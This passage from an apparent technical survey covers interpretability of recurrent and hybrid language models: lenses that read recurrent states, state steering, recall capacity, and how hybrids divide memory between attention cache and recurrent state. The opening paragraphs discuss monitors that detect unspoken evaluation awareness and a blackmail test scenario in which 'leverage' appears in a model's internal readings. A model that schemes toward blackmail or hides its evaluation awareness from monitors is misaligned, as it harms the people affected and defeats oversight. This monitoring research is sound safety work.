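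A monitor can supply such a cue by copying the conversation and adding a question such as "Is the preceding transcript from an evaluation?" The model's own queries then search the whole cache, and the monitor can read either the answer or the residual stream where the answer begins. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the model may combine clues it had not yet put together, and that a deceptive model may answer falsely. Reading the residual stream instead of the answer could help with false answers, but the question could still prompt the model to make a new inference.

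Reading every position shows an assessment as it forms. In one test, a user wrote that all their pain was gone after 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. At the word "is", before the user had asked for anything, the lens returned "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". In the blackmail scenario, "leverage" appeared as the model read the emails about the executive's affair. By the time the model replies, such words may no longer rank highly at the latest position.

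Some steps may appear only at positions that look empty. In their experiments with rows of dots, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to every dot at every layer, subtracted the average over other questions and combined the scores. A second language model then picked the likely intermediate values from the top 50 candidates and was right 82 to 94 per cent of the time. When the model being read got a sum of two facts wrong, both facts were usually readable at the dots and only their sum was missing.

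The computation needed to read everything depends on the tool. The rough figures below are for a model like Gemma 3-4B, with 34 layers, residual vectors of 2,560 numbers and, for simplicity, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Running the model itself takes about 4 billion multiplications per token.

| Tool | Work per position | For 10,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens, 30 chosen words, all layers | 2.6 million multiplications | under 0.1 per cent of the model's own work |
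| Jacobian lens, whole vocabulary, all layers | 11 billion multiplications | nearly three times the model's own work |
| Natural language autoencoder, one layer | about 500 generated tokens | 5 million generated tokens |

Checking for a short list of words therefore takes little enough compute to do at every position, but it will miss any concept not on the list. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in texts of more than about 10,000 tokens. Smaller verbalisers might reduce the compute needed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) found that a compact reader based on Qwen3-4B did better on vectors from larger models than verbalisers matched to those models.

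Sampling positions at random saves money but works only for information that is readable at many positions. If a secret word is readable at 14 per cent of positions, 50 random samples will almost certainly include one of them. If a suspicion is readable at 20 positions out of 5,000, the chance is about 18 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had this problem in the blackmail scenario. They described 50 random positions in each of the model's long replies, and the descriptions mentioned suspicion of a test less often than the replies did. Even some positions right next to the written remark showed no sign of it.

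*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) instead reads the Jacobian lens at 11 chosen points in the input, the reasoning and the output. Punctuation and the ends of messages are good candidates. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to describe J-space contents in short phrases. At most positions the phrases resembled the upcoming text, but at full stops, line breaks and closing tags they were often comments on the situation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) mention another approach, "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoders. Averaging over a turn would leave one vector to read, but a signal at a single position in a 500-token turn would shrink to a five-hundredth of its strength.

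More readings also mean more false alarms. A test that raises a false alarm at one in 1,000 positions will raise about ten in a conversation of 10,000 tokens. A monitor could therefore run the short word list everywhere and use the verbaliser only where several neighbouring positions raise an alarm. It would have to do this while the model is running, or rerun the conversation later. Neither is possible for the columns of a trained cache, which were not computed from a residual stream.

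## Reading the recurrent state directly

A purely recurrent model has no cache columns to inspect, so most of what it keeps from earlier tokens has to be in its recurrent state. The first attempts to inspect such models mostly read the residual stream, using tools built for transformers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested these tools on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent model family. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, as it does in transformers. Linear probes also found the right answer in models that had learned to answer falsely whenever the prompt mentioned "Bob". The paper also tested steering the state itself. When the difference between the states produced by "Use French" and "Write in English" was added once, just before the reply, RWKV replied in French. In tests on other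 behaviors, steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because a change to the residual stream enters the state anyway. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) used patching to find where Mamba recalls facts such as Michael Jordan's sport. The important positions and layers were much like those in a transformer, but such facts come from the slow weights, so the result is little evidence about how Mamba remembers the text it is reading.

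### A Jacobian lens for the state

Wang and Reid built a Jacobian lens for the state. The lens for the residual stream averages the effect of a small change in a residual vector on the model's final-layer vectors. The state version does the same for a small change in $s_t$, which can act in two ways. It changes what the layer outputs at position $t$, and it changes the next state, which affects the layer's later outputs. If $Z$ is the sum of the final-layer vectors over the positions in a text, the two effects are

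$$r_t = \frac{\partial Z}{\partial y_t}\,C_t, \qquad g_t = r_t + g_{t+1}A_{t+1}$$

$r_t$ covers only the path through the layer's current output $y_t$. The second equation runs backwards from the end of the text and adds the paths through the same layer's later outputs. Averaging $r_t$ over 1,000 Wikipedia passages gives the "readout-only" lens, and averaging $g_t$ gives the "full-path" lens. Either lens maps a state to a vector in the final layer's coordinates, and the unembedding converts that vector into a ranked list of words.

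The readout-only lens weights each number in the state by its effect on the current output, while the full-path lens also counts all its later effects. Suppose two numbers have the same effect on the current output, but one halves at each token and the other keeps 90 per cent of its value. The readout-only lens gives them equal weight. In a long text, the full-path lens gives the first about twice that weight and the second about ten times that weight.

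As a control, Wang and Reid shuffled the numbers in the state before applying the lens. If the lens found words only because the state is so large, it would still find them after shuffling.

The lenses were tested on Anthropic's six sets of prompts, in which the model has to compute a concept that the prompt doesn't state. A concept scores 1 if it ranks first in the readout at any layer, about 0.5 if its best rank is tenth, and 0 if its best rank is 100th or worse. The table shows the results for Mamba-2, with the full-path lens used for the state.

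| Task | Residual, logit lens | Residual, Jacobian lens | State | State, shuffled | State and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.379 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.021 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.056 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.164 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.049 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.022 | 0.231 |
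| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.040 | 0.714 |

Reading the state scored higher than both residual lenses on every task, and shuffling removed most of the information recovered from the state. On arithmetic, the state scored 0.795 and the Jacobian lens scored 0.460, but that gap is partly due to a flaw in the lens. One of the 2,560 coordinates in Mamba-2's residual stream is typically about 128 times as large as the median one, which makes the Jacobian lens's directions for different words nearly parallel. The tuned lens, which also reads the residual stream, scored 0.666.

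The typo result is weaker evidence about memory than it seems, because the lens reads the state after the current token has updated it. On this task, the current token itself writes the correction into the state. When Wang and Reid read the state before that update, the overall pattern changed only on the typo task.

The last column adds the two readouts after scaling each to the same length. This combination did best on five of the six tasks, so the state and the residual stream reveal partly different information. In all four Mamba models tested, a plain sum of the two readouts beat the residual Jacobian lens on at least five tasks. The difference between the state and the residual stream can be smaller when measured with probes. In *S0 Tuning* (2026), a probe for task-relevant information about programming problems reached an AUC of 0.93 from the state and 0.90 from the residual stream.

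### Seattle, May and eighty words

One of the two-step prompts asks what lies north of the US state with the Space Needle. The tower is in Seattle, which the prompt doesn't name. After Mamba-2 read "Needle", both lenses returned "Seattle". In the state at layer 28, "Seattle" stayed in first place until the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model read "its northern border", and it regained first place only at the last token.

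The model answered correctly, but "Seattle" may not have been a step towards the answer. The model could have gone from the Space Needle to Washington State and then to Canada without identifying the city.

A question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald gave the opposite result. "May" became prominent in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never entered the state's top 100, yet Mamba-2 still gave the right month number, 5. Presumably the state stored the stone, or something derived from it, and the model computed the month only when needed. A search of the state for "May" cannot detect information stored in that form.

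Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 countries, first names, surnames and cities. As each list went on, they counted how many of the words read so far were in the lens's top five at any layer, and averaged the counts over the last quarter of the list.

| Model | Type | Read from | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | recurrent | state | 7.5 |
| Mamba-2 | recurrent | state | 6.7 |
| Mamba-3 | recurrent | state | 5.9 |
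| Nemotron 3.5 | hybrid | state | 3.1 |
| Pythia | transformer | residual stream | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | transformer | residual stream | 0.7 |

The transformers keep the list in their attention caches, which the residual lens doesn't read, so their counts don't show that they remember less. Nemotron also has an attention cache, which its count doesn't include.

The counts don't measure the total memory of the recurrent models either. Wang and Reid found 0.3 words when they read only some of Mamba-1's layers, and 7.5 when they read 63 layers of the same model with the same states. For Mamba-2, the count rose from 3.1 to 6.7 when they read 63 layers instead of 23. The state lens can read only 23 layers in Mamba-3 and Nemotron, so words had fewer chances to reach a top five.

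The count also depends on the method. Breaking the lens output down into a mixture of up to 25 word directions instead gave about 18.6 list words in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. No version of the test required the model to recall anything, and a word in sixth place counts as missing even if the model could retrieve it. Conversely, "Tokyo" might rank highly partly because the model is reading a list of cities.

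### Saying a concept and reasoning with it

To find out whether a model uses the words that the lens reads, Wang and Reid edited the state. Let $x$ be the state written as one long vector, and let $a$ and $b$ be the lens directions for the current word and the new one, both of length one. The simplest edit moves the amount of $a$ over to $b$:

$$x + (x^{\top}a)(b - a)$$

If $x^{\top}a$ is negative, this edit pushes the state away from the new word. "Sign-guarded" steering uses the absolute value $|x^{\top}a|$, so each edit pushes towards $b$ and away from $a$. A third edit swaps the amounts of $a$ and $b$, as in Anthropic's experiments on transformers.

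Suppose $a$ is (1, 0), $b$ is (0, 1) and the state is (−2, 1). The simple edit gives (0, −1) and the exchange gives (1, −2), so both reduce the amount of the new word, $b$. Sign-guarded steering gives (−4, 3), which increases it.

In the first test, the model had to name a member of a category. In one case it would have named Canada, and the researchers edited towards Brazil. They counted the edit as a success if "Brazil" became one of the five most likely next tokens. In the second test, the model had to use the new concept. For example, if Newton replaces Einstein in a question about the scientist's first name, the answer should be "Isaac". The table shows the successes with sign-guarded steering.

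| Model | Says the word, state edited | Says the word, both edited | Reasons with it, state edited | Reasons with it, both edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 290 of 446 | 426 of 446 | 1 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 258 of 335 | 333 of 335 | 2 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 662 of 728 | 677 of 728 | 16 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 489 of 621 | 621 of 621 | 5 of 90 | 1 of 90 |

"Both" means the state and the residual stream. Editing the state alone made the models output the word in most cases. Exchanging the amounts in the state worked far less often, succeeding 0 to 31 times per model. Random directions of matching size had almost no effect. But the high success rates depend on strong edits. With a small fixed edit size, sign-guarded steering succeeded in only 49 of the 335 Mamba-2 trials, although it improved the new word's rank in 332.

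The models seldom reasoned with the new concept. When the researchers edited both the state and the residual stream, all four models answered the Einstein question with "Newton". Mamba-3 gave the new concept itself in 74 of the 90 trials and the requested answer in none. In one trial, replacing "elephant" with "snake" in the state alone produced the correct "tongue", while editing both places produced "snake". The stronger push towards a word may interfere with the computation that should follow from it, but Wang and Reid's data don't show whether it does.

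These are small models, and the unedited Mamba-3 answered only 27 of the 90 original questions correctly. The 16 successes are therefore more impressive than they look, although one of those trials met the criterion without an edit.

Mamba-2 is the harder case because its state was so readable. When Wang and Reid removed up to ten word directions from the state at each of 33 middle layers, the model still got all 37 of its originally correct answers right. Either it had the same information elsewhere, or it relied on parts of the state that the lens doesn't translate into words. Whole states can matter, since copying the recurrent states of three layers from another prompt redirected retrieval 99 per cent of the time in the hybrid model of *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026).

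Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, edited single writes instead of the accumulated state. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, each token writes an outer product into the state matrix. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns vectors, which cannot replace an outer product, so Young trained one whose dictionary entries are outer products. At 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B, replacing the model's write with a dictionary entry disturbed the output less than deleting the write did.

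Young also derived how an added outer product $v w^{\top}$ changes the score of a word at a later position $t$. If the model makes the addition at position $t_0$ and $u$ is the word's row in the unembedding, the change is roughly

$$(\alpha_{t_0+1}\cdots\alpha_t)\,(w^{\top}q_t)\,(v^{\top}u)$$

The first factor is the share that survives the decay, the second is the match with the later query, and the third is how strongly the retrieved vector promotes the word. The formula omits the delta rule's erasing, so it works best when later keys barely overlap with $w$. For eight dictionary entries, its predictions matched the measured changes with a median $R^2$ of 0.98. For directions chosen to promote particular words, it correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 84.6 per cent of the time, but it predicted the size of the change poorly.

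These directions can also steer the model's text. Young took words that initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th and wrote their directions into the state at three successive tokens, at three times the usual strength. The words then appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third. But the same edit had no effect in Mamba-2, and in one head of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the replacement test gave chance-level results.

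### A memory that looks like noise

A recurrent state shows very little without a lens. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared the raw states of a small Mamba model and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, meaning they all pointed in almost exactly the same direction, and whatever distinguishes one text from another is in the tiny differences between the states.

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) explains how a state can hold an orderly list and still look random. The models in the paper read key-value pairs such as "A 6 B 3 C 7" and have to give the right value when a key appears again. The ideal memory for this would be a table with a column for every possible key and a row for every possible value, with a 1 for each pair in the text and a 0 everywhere else. With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, the table would have more than a million cells,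 nearly all of them 0.

A trained Mamba layer stores a compressed version. If $H$ is the ideal table, the state is

$$H' = E\,H\,\tilde{E}^{\top} = \sum_n (E v_n)(\tilde{E} k_n)^{\top}$$

where $v_n$ and $k_n$ mark the value and key of pair $n$, and the matrices $E$ and $\tilde{E}$ give each token a much shorter vector. The short vectors of different tokens are nearly orthogonal, which is possible even when there are far more tokens than dimensions. Each number in $H'$ mixes contributions from all the pairs, so the state looks like noise. But anyone with the model's weights can reverse the compression, since

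$$E^{\top} H' \tilde{E} \approx H$$

Koren and colleagues recovered the original table from a trained one-layer model using a more general version of this projection. They compare the mechanism to hashing, a programming technique that stores items under short codes computed from the items themselves.

The layer also has to link each value to a key that arrived one token earlier. Before the recurrent step, Mamba applies a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. When the layer reaches "6", it also has access to "A" and can store 6 under A. Without the convolution, the simplified model failed completely at recall.

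For a state with $D$ value dimensions and $N$ key dimensions, a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and $F$ pairs in the text, Koren and colleagues estimate the chance of recalling a value as

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F+N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first square root measures how far the right value stands out from the noise. The second is roughly how high the best of $V$ wrong values will score by luck. With $D = 32$, $N = 64$ and 1,024 tokens, the formula gives a 91 per cent chance of recall for 16 pairs, 61 per cent for 64 and 12 per cent for 256. Recall fades gradually, and there is no point at which the state is full.

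The formula applies to a simplified layer without gates or nonlinear steps. Complete one-layer Mamba models follow the same curve after one constant is fitted. Pretrained language models show only the general trend that accuracy falls as the number of pairs grows. Their states would also be harder to decompress, because in a deep model the key for "Marta" may be computed from a residual vector that means something like "the nurse on duty", and there is no complete list of such meanings to project onto.

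When decompression works, it also shows which words belong together, unlike the Jacobian lens. In effect, it tries every key and returns the value stored under each.

A linear probe can fail to recover a stored value even when the state is read with the right query. In *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026), a linear probe applied to the result of reading a matrix state with the model's own query never came close to the right value vector. The same kind of probe came close 67 per cent of the time when applied to the last hidden vector before the model's output layer. Later steps had evidently turned what the model retrieved into a form that a linear probe could use, so the first probe's failure did not mean that the value was missing.

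### Failing to store and failing to retrieve

In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested the usual explanation for recall errors in recurrent models, which is that the fixed-size state runs out of room. Their prompt names a person, lists a phone book and then asks for that person's number, so the model can ignore every other entry and keep only ten digits. Two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters still did worse as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

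Yarden and colleagues then checked whether the information reached the state. They replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained linear probes to identify the right profession from the state after the model had read the entry. The probes had to be large because the state of a single layer contains 1,048,576 numbers, 256 times as many as the residual vector. The probes did better, and succeeded at earlier layers, when the entry had the "target" label, which points to a problem with storage.

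In Mamba, the selection gate, $\Delta_t$, controls what the state stores. The model computes it from the current token's residual vector. It then multiplies the old state by $e^{\Delta_t A}$, where $A$ is a negative number learned in training, and adds the new token with a strength proportional to $\Delta_t$. If $A$ is −1, a gate of 0.01 keeps 99 per cent of the old state and adds very little of the new token, while a gate of 1 keeps 37 per cent and adds the token 100 times as strongly. To remember the right ten-digit number, the model should open the gate for its digits and nearly close it for other tokens.

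The researchers copied the gate values for the ten digits from the run with the label into the run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the labelled run, and copying in the other direction lowered it just as much. Shrinking the ten gates brought accuracy close to zero, while multiplying them by a large enough factor made it nearly perfect, so the state already had room for the number.

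A stronger write could also make up for poor retrieval, because even an imperfect query picks up a strong trace. The gate experiments alone do not rule this out. But the probes, which do not depend on the model's own query, also recovered less information from the state when the label was missing.

The cause seems to be that, without the label, the right entry is identified too late in the stack of layers. The model has to connect the entry with a name it read hundreds of tokens earlier. A probe on the residual stream could fully identify the right entry only after nearly ten layers, compared with one or two when the label was present, and the gates reflected this several layers later still. But copying the gates helped most in the early and middle layers, so some of the layers that should have stored the entry had already failed to do so by the time the later gates could respond to it.

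Other models store a value and then fail to retrieve it. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) examined small models that had not learned a recall task and answered correctly 3 to 14 per cent of the time. A linear decoder recovered the value in 52 per cent of cases when it read their memory with the key under which the pair had been stored, and in about 5 per cent when it used the key of a different pair from the same text. Roughly half of the values were therefore in memory under the right keys, but the models had not learned to produce queries that retrieve them. In models that had learned the task, the decoder recovered 88 per cent of the values.

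The two results come from different situations, since the small models had failed to learn recall at all, while the phone-book models could do it when the right entry was easy to recognise. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that ordinary training does little to teach recall. They also report that, in a test that always supplied the correct preceding tokens, a softmax model learned to copy from its context but a comparable linear-attention model did not do so reliably.

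Both methods could be applied to the nurse prompt. Suppose a recurrent model answers "Peter". If a decoder that uses the key stored with "Marta" can still recover her name from the state, the model failed to retrieve it. If it can't, the next step is to rerun the prompt with a larger gate at position 7. If the answer then changes to "Marta", the state had room for the name and the original write was too weak to last.

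## How hybrid models divide memory between cache and recurrent state

Most large language models with recurrent layers also have some softmax-attention layers. When such a hybrid model processes "Marta" at position 7, it writes to both a column of the attention cache and the recurrent state. Experiments that separate the two show that the model uses them for different things.

### The layouts in use

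Hybrids usually stack many recurrent layers with a few full-attention layers, as *SinkState* (2026) describes. In Qwen3.5-27B, one attention layer follows every three Gated DeltaNet layers, and Qwen's model card lists 16 such groups, or 64 layers. Granite-4.0-H has only four attention layers among 40, and the rest use Mamba-2. Nemotron-H also has four, with 24 Mamba-2 layers. Kimi Linear's recurrent layers follow a gated delta rule like Gated DeltaNet's, according to *STEPQuant* (2026). Falcon-H1 instead runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side in every block and adds their outputs. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) calls this design a parallel hybrid.

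The Qwen team's models from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 combine Gated DeltaNet with full attention, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). The team's preview of Qwen4 keeps Gated DeltaNet but replaces full attention with sparse attention, which selects parts of the context and reads only those.

In a sequential hybrid, only the attention layers keep a cache, so Qwen3.5-27B's cache is a quarter of the size it would be if all 64 layers used the same kind of attention. The recurrent state of its other 48 layers contains about 38 million numbers in total, stored as 48 matrices of 128 × 128 in each layer.

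Each recurrent layer also keeps a convolution history, which contains the inputs to its short convolution for the last four tokens. In *Beyond K/V Caches*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) zeroed this history in Qwen3.5-9B and let the model read four more tokens. They then restored the correct recurrent state in one copy of the run and the correct convolution history in another. Four tokens later, new input had overwritten the damaged entries in both copies, but the copy with the restored recurrent state made predictions about ten times closer to normal. Its KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of predictions) was 0.007, against 0.070 for the other copy, because the error had moved into the recurrent state, where it lasted longer.

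### Why builders keep some attention

Removing attention entirely would save more memory but weaken recall. Borobia and colleagues cite a comparison of 72 models in which hybrids with three to six linear layers for each softmax layer recalled about as well as transformers. Even fewer attention heads may be enough. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes converting a transformer into a hybrid that keeps only the heads responsible for retrieval. This hybrid performed about as well as those with many more attention heads, and its recurrent part could also be smaller.

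Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, gives a formal reason to combine the two. In the task he analyses, a model reads a string of $n$ bits and then a position $j$, and must compute

$$Y_j \oplus (Y_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus Y_n)$$

The part in brackets is the parity of the string, which is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s. The answer is yes if bit $j$ differs from the parity. For the string 1011, the parity is 1 and bit 2 is 0, so the answer for $j = 2$ is yes.

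A recurrent layer can update the parity at each bit, and attention can look up bit $j$ once the model has read $j$. A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can therefore answer immediately. A purely recurrent model reads the bits before it knows $j$, so its state must contain the answer for every possible $j$. Two different strings can have the same answer for every $j$ only if they differ in every bit, so the state needs at least $n-1$ bits. Writing out reasoning afterwards cannot restore bits the state has lost. A pure attention model still has all the bits, but the number of reasoning tokens it needs to compute their parity grows at least as fast as some power of the prompt's length. The proof assumes the models store numbers with a fixed precision.

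### Keeping one store at a time

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used a method they call split-prefill. They let a model process a context and saved its cache and recurrent state (including the convolution history). They then emptied one of the two stores and gave the model a question. The whole model processes the question as usual and adds its tokens to both stores, so the test measures only what each store carries over from the context.

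Two of the four tasks required the model to recall an exact item, either the value for a key in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries or the item at a given position in a short list. The other two tested how the model responded. In one, the context included an instruction to answer only in a particular language, and the question that followed was in English. In the other, the context described a persona, such as a pirate or a robot, and another language model judged whether the answer to a neutral question matched the persona.

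The table gives the percentage of correct or fitting answers on three of the tasks for six of the nine models tested.

| Model | Dictionary, cache only | Dictionary, state only | Language, cache only | Language, state only | Persona, cache only | Persona, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89 | 0 | 1 | 70 | 14 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99 | 0 | 8 | 83 | 31 | 66 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 64 | 0 | 1 | 79 | 6 | 28 |
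| Falcon-H1-34B | 85 | 0 | 25 | 41 | 33 | 18 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 94 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 14 | 80 |
| Jamba2-3B | 77 | 0 | 7 | 55 | 36 | 75 |

With both the cache and the recurrent state, every model here except Jamba2-3B scored at least 99 on the dictionary and at least 94 on language. List scores followed the same pattern as the dictionary scores. Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, the two models that Afendulev and colleagues studied most closely, kept 64 to 98 per cent of their full exact-recall accuracy with the cache alone and none of it with the state alone.

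The division is less clear in the larger Falcon models. In the 7B and 34B versions, the cache alone preserved the persona slightly better than the state did, and in the 34B version it also preserved a good part of the language instruction. The parallel layout can't fully explain this, because the 3B version has it too. Jamba2-3B gave the correct dictionary value more often without its recurrent state (77 per cent) than with it (59 per cent), so the state apparently interfered with recall.

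The zeros are surprising because recurrent layers can learn to recall thousands of pairs. A state that was too small wouldn't explain them, since very short dictionaries and lists gave the same result. When training can use attention for exact recall, the recurrent layers seem not to learn it too. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, found something similar when they switched off attention in two RecurrentGemma models and a Jamba model. None of the models could find a sentence hidden in a long text, even when the prompt repeated the text. Keeping about 15 per cent of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval.

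### An instruction the model can name but doesn't follow

Afendulev and colleagues also asked the models which language they had been told to use. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B named the language in English ("French") 90 per cent of the time, but it answered ordinary questions in the required language only about 1 per cent of the time. With only the recurrent state, it named the language in that language ("Français") 95 per cent of the time.

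The contrast is weaker in other models. Qwen3.5-4B named the language in English only half the time with its cache alone, and Falcon-H1-3B seldom named the language in the language itself with its state alone. The test used only 20 languages, so the larger test of ordinary questions is better evidence that the models follow the instruction through the state.

The answer "Français" also doesn't prove that the state stores the instruction as a retrievable fact. A model already disposed to write in French could answer correctly just by naming the language it is writing in.

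A pure transformer follows "Answer only in French" using only an attention cache, so a cache can control the language of a response. The hybrids must have learned to rely on their recurrent layers for this, perhaps because an instruction about language applies to every token of the answer and each recurrent layer uses its state at every token. Afendulev and colleagues did not test this explanation.

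### Whether emptying a store distorts the result

An empty recurrent state normally occurs only at the start of a text. In the cache-only test, the model has a cache full of earlier tokens but an empty recurrent state, a combination that ordinary training never produces. The model might answer in English because an empty state leads to its default behavior, even if the cache could control the language under normal conditions.

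Deleting whole layers is a harsher test than split-prefill, which leaves every layer running and empties only its memory of the context. Borobia and colleagues removed all 18 recurrent layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.6 to 268,337. Removing its six attention layers raised it only to 625. Much of the damage in the first case comes from removing so many layers, whatever their type, because removing 18 layers at random raised the perplexity to about 1.7 million on average. The gap between 268,337 and 625 is therefore weak evidence that recurrent layers matter far more for ordinary prediction.

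Afendulev and colleagues also ran a test called state-swap, which combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another so that neither store was empty. Each context had its own dictionary and its own language instruction. If context A maps a key to "wood" and includes an instruction to use German, and context B maps the same key to "steel" and includes an instruction to use French, A's cache combined with B's state should produce "wood" in a French sentence.

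Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B gave the value from the cache in the language of the state's context on every example, in both directions. Falcon-H1-3B did so at least 99 per cent of the time and Kimi-Linear-48B at least 98 per cent. In Falcon-H1-34B, the value always came from the cache, but the language matched the state's context only 71 to 72 per cent of the time.

An empty state cannot explain this result, so the swap addresses the main part of the objection. The combination is still unusual, because no single text would produce a cache and a state that disagree. The swap also tests only which store prevails when the two conflict. A's cache contains an instruction to use German, and B's state was computed from a text that included "steel", so either store may have had some influence that the other outweighed. The swap covered only the dictionary and language tasks, so the results for personas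 and for the two memory tests described next rest on split-prefill alone.

### Words that were never in the list

In the first memory test, the context was a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream", and the question was whether the exact word "sleep" had been in it. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes for 87 per cent of such associated words, but for only 10 per cent of unrelated words. With only its cache, it never wrongly answered yes.

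The state-only model answered yes 98 per cent of the time when the word had been in the list. Its state therefore held a good deal of information about the list, although the model scored zero at retrieving dictionary values. It could distinguish words that fitted the list from words that didn't, but not which of the fitting words had appeared.

Interference in a linear memory could produce this kind of error. Suppose a layer stores nine words with keys of length one, and the key for "sleep", a word it has not stored, overlaps with each stored key by 0.3. If the layer adds up these overlaps, "sleep" gets a total of 2.7, more than the 1 that a stored word gets for matching its own key.

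The second test used words that could be assembled from parts of others in the list, such as "sunlight" after "sunflower" and "moonlight". The state-only version of Qwen3.5-4B wrongly accepted 32 per cent of these, compared with 18 per cent when only the first part had appeared and 5 per cent when only the second had. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state keeps the parts of words but loses which parts belonged together.

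Neither effect was clear in Qwen3.5-27B, the largest Qwen model tested. It wrongly accepted 29 per cent of associated words with either store alone. With only its recurrent state, it scored 52 per cent on the assembled words and about the same when only one part had appeared. With only its cache, Falcon-H1-7B wrongly accepted more than half of both the associated and the unrelated words, so it had a general bias towards answering yes.

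### How the recurrent state directs attention

*Who Asks, Who Answers* shows that recurrent layers also contribute to exact retrieval. Each prompt contains eight pairs such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", a question about the value of one key, and the start of the reply, "The value of mango is", so the next token should be "wood". When the researchers cut off Qwen3.5-9B after a given layer, it chose among the eight values no better than chance until they included layer 19, an attention layer they call a reader.

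The first three recurrent layers are called the Encode block. Switching off the block's recurrent computation reduced accuracy to 1 per cent, but replacing the block with a fixed linear map, applied to each token separately, brought accuracy back to 100 per cent. So for this task, the block only has to put each token's identity into a form that later layers can use, and it doesn't need to carry information from earlier tokens. The linear map did make ordinary text prediction worse, raising perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7.

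The Address block consists of the three recurrent layers just before the reader. One experiment used two prompts with the same dictionary, one asking about "banana" and the other about "ginger". Copying the Address block's output at the last token from the banana run into the ginger run made the model give the value for "banana" instead of "ginger". This worked in 97 to 99 per cent of cases across three prompt formats, while copying any other recurrent block's output never worked.

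Copying only the Address block's recurrent state also redirected the answer, while copying the block's input at the last token had no effect. So the target came from the recurrent state, which had stored it when the model read the question.

The Address block acts on the reader's query. The right entry got the most attention in only about half the prompts when the researchers computed the query without the block, but in every prompt when they computed only the keys without it.

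Deleting the block would have made it look less important than it was. In the main prompt format, the reader's attention to the right entry fell from 83 to 6 per cent without the block, but accuracy stayed at 100 per cent because later attention layers recovered the answer. Copying between two ordinary runs revealed the block's role because it gave those layers a valid target for the wrong question.

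### The same job in different models

The researchers also moved Address blocks between models. Granite-4.0-H-1B answered 1 per cent of questions correctly without its own block and 92 per cent with the block from Qwen3.5-0.8B. The two models use different recurrent rules and different residual streams, so they fitted linear maps between them, but left both models' weights unchanged. A linear map without the Qwen block reached only 24 per cent, so the map alone does not explain the result.

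Transfer between the larger models worked well in only one direction. The 7-billion-parameter Granite reached 94 per cent accuracy with the block from Qwen3.5-9B, but Granite's blocks raised Qwen's accuracy only from 35 to 46 per cent. This second result was measured after the first reader so that later readers could not compensate. Granite's target passes through two Address blocks with an attention layer between them, which makes it harder to fit into Qwen's single gap.

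The same researchers measured how often Qwen3.5 models still answered correctly without their Address blocks, and how often copying those blocks redirected the answer.

| Model | Correct without Address blocks (%) | Redirected by copying (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 6 | 99 |
| 2B | 41 | 100 |
| 4B | 94 | 70 |
| 9B | 92 | 98 |
| 27B | 100 | 98 |
| 35B-A3B | 34 | 75 |

In models with up to 9 billion parameters, one block directs several readers, because the first reader's result also guides the later ones. In the two largest models, different blocks direct different readers, and the researchers had to copy several blocks together to change the answer. An experiment that edited only one block of Qwen3.5-27B could easily miss the mechanism. The last row is for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it isn't simply the next size up from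 the 27B model.

### Why the two findings are compatible

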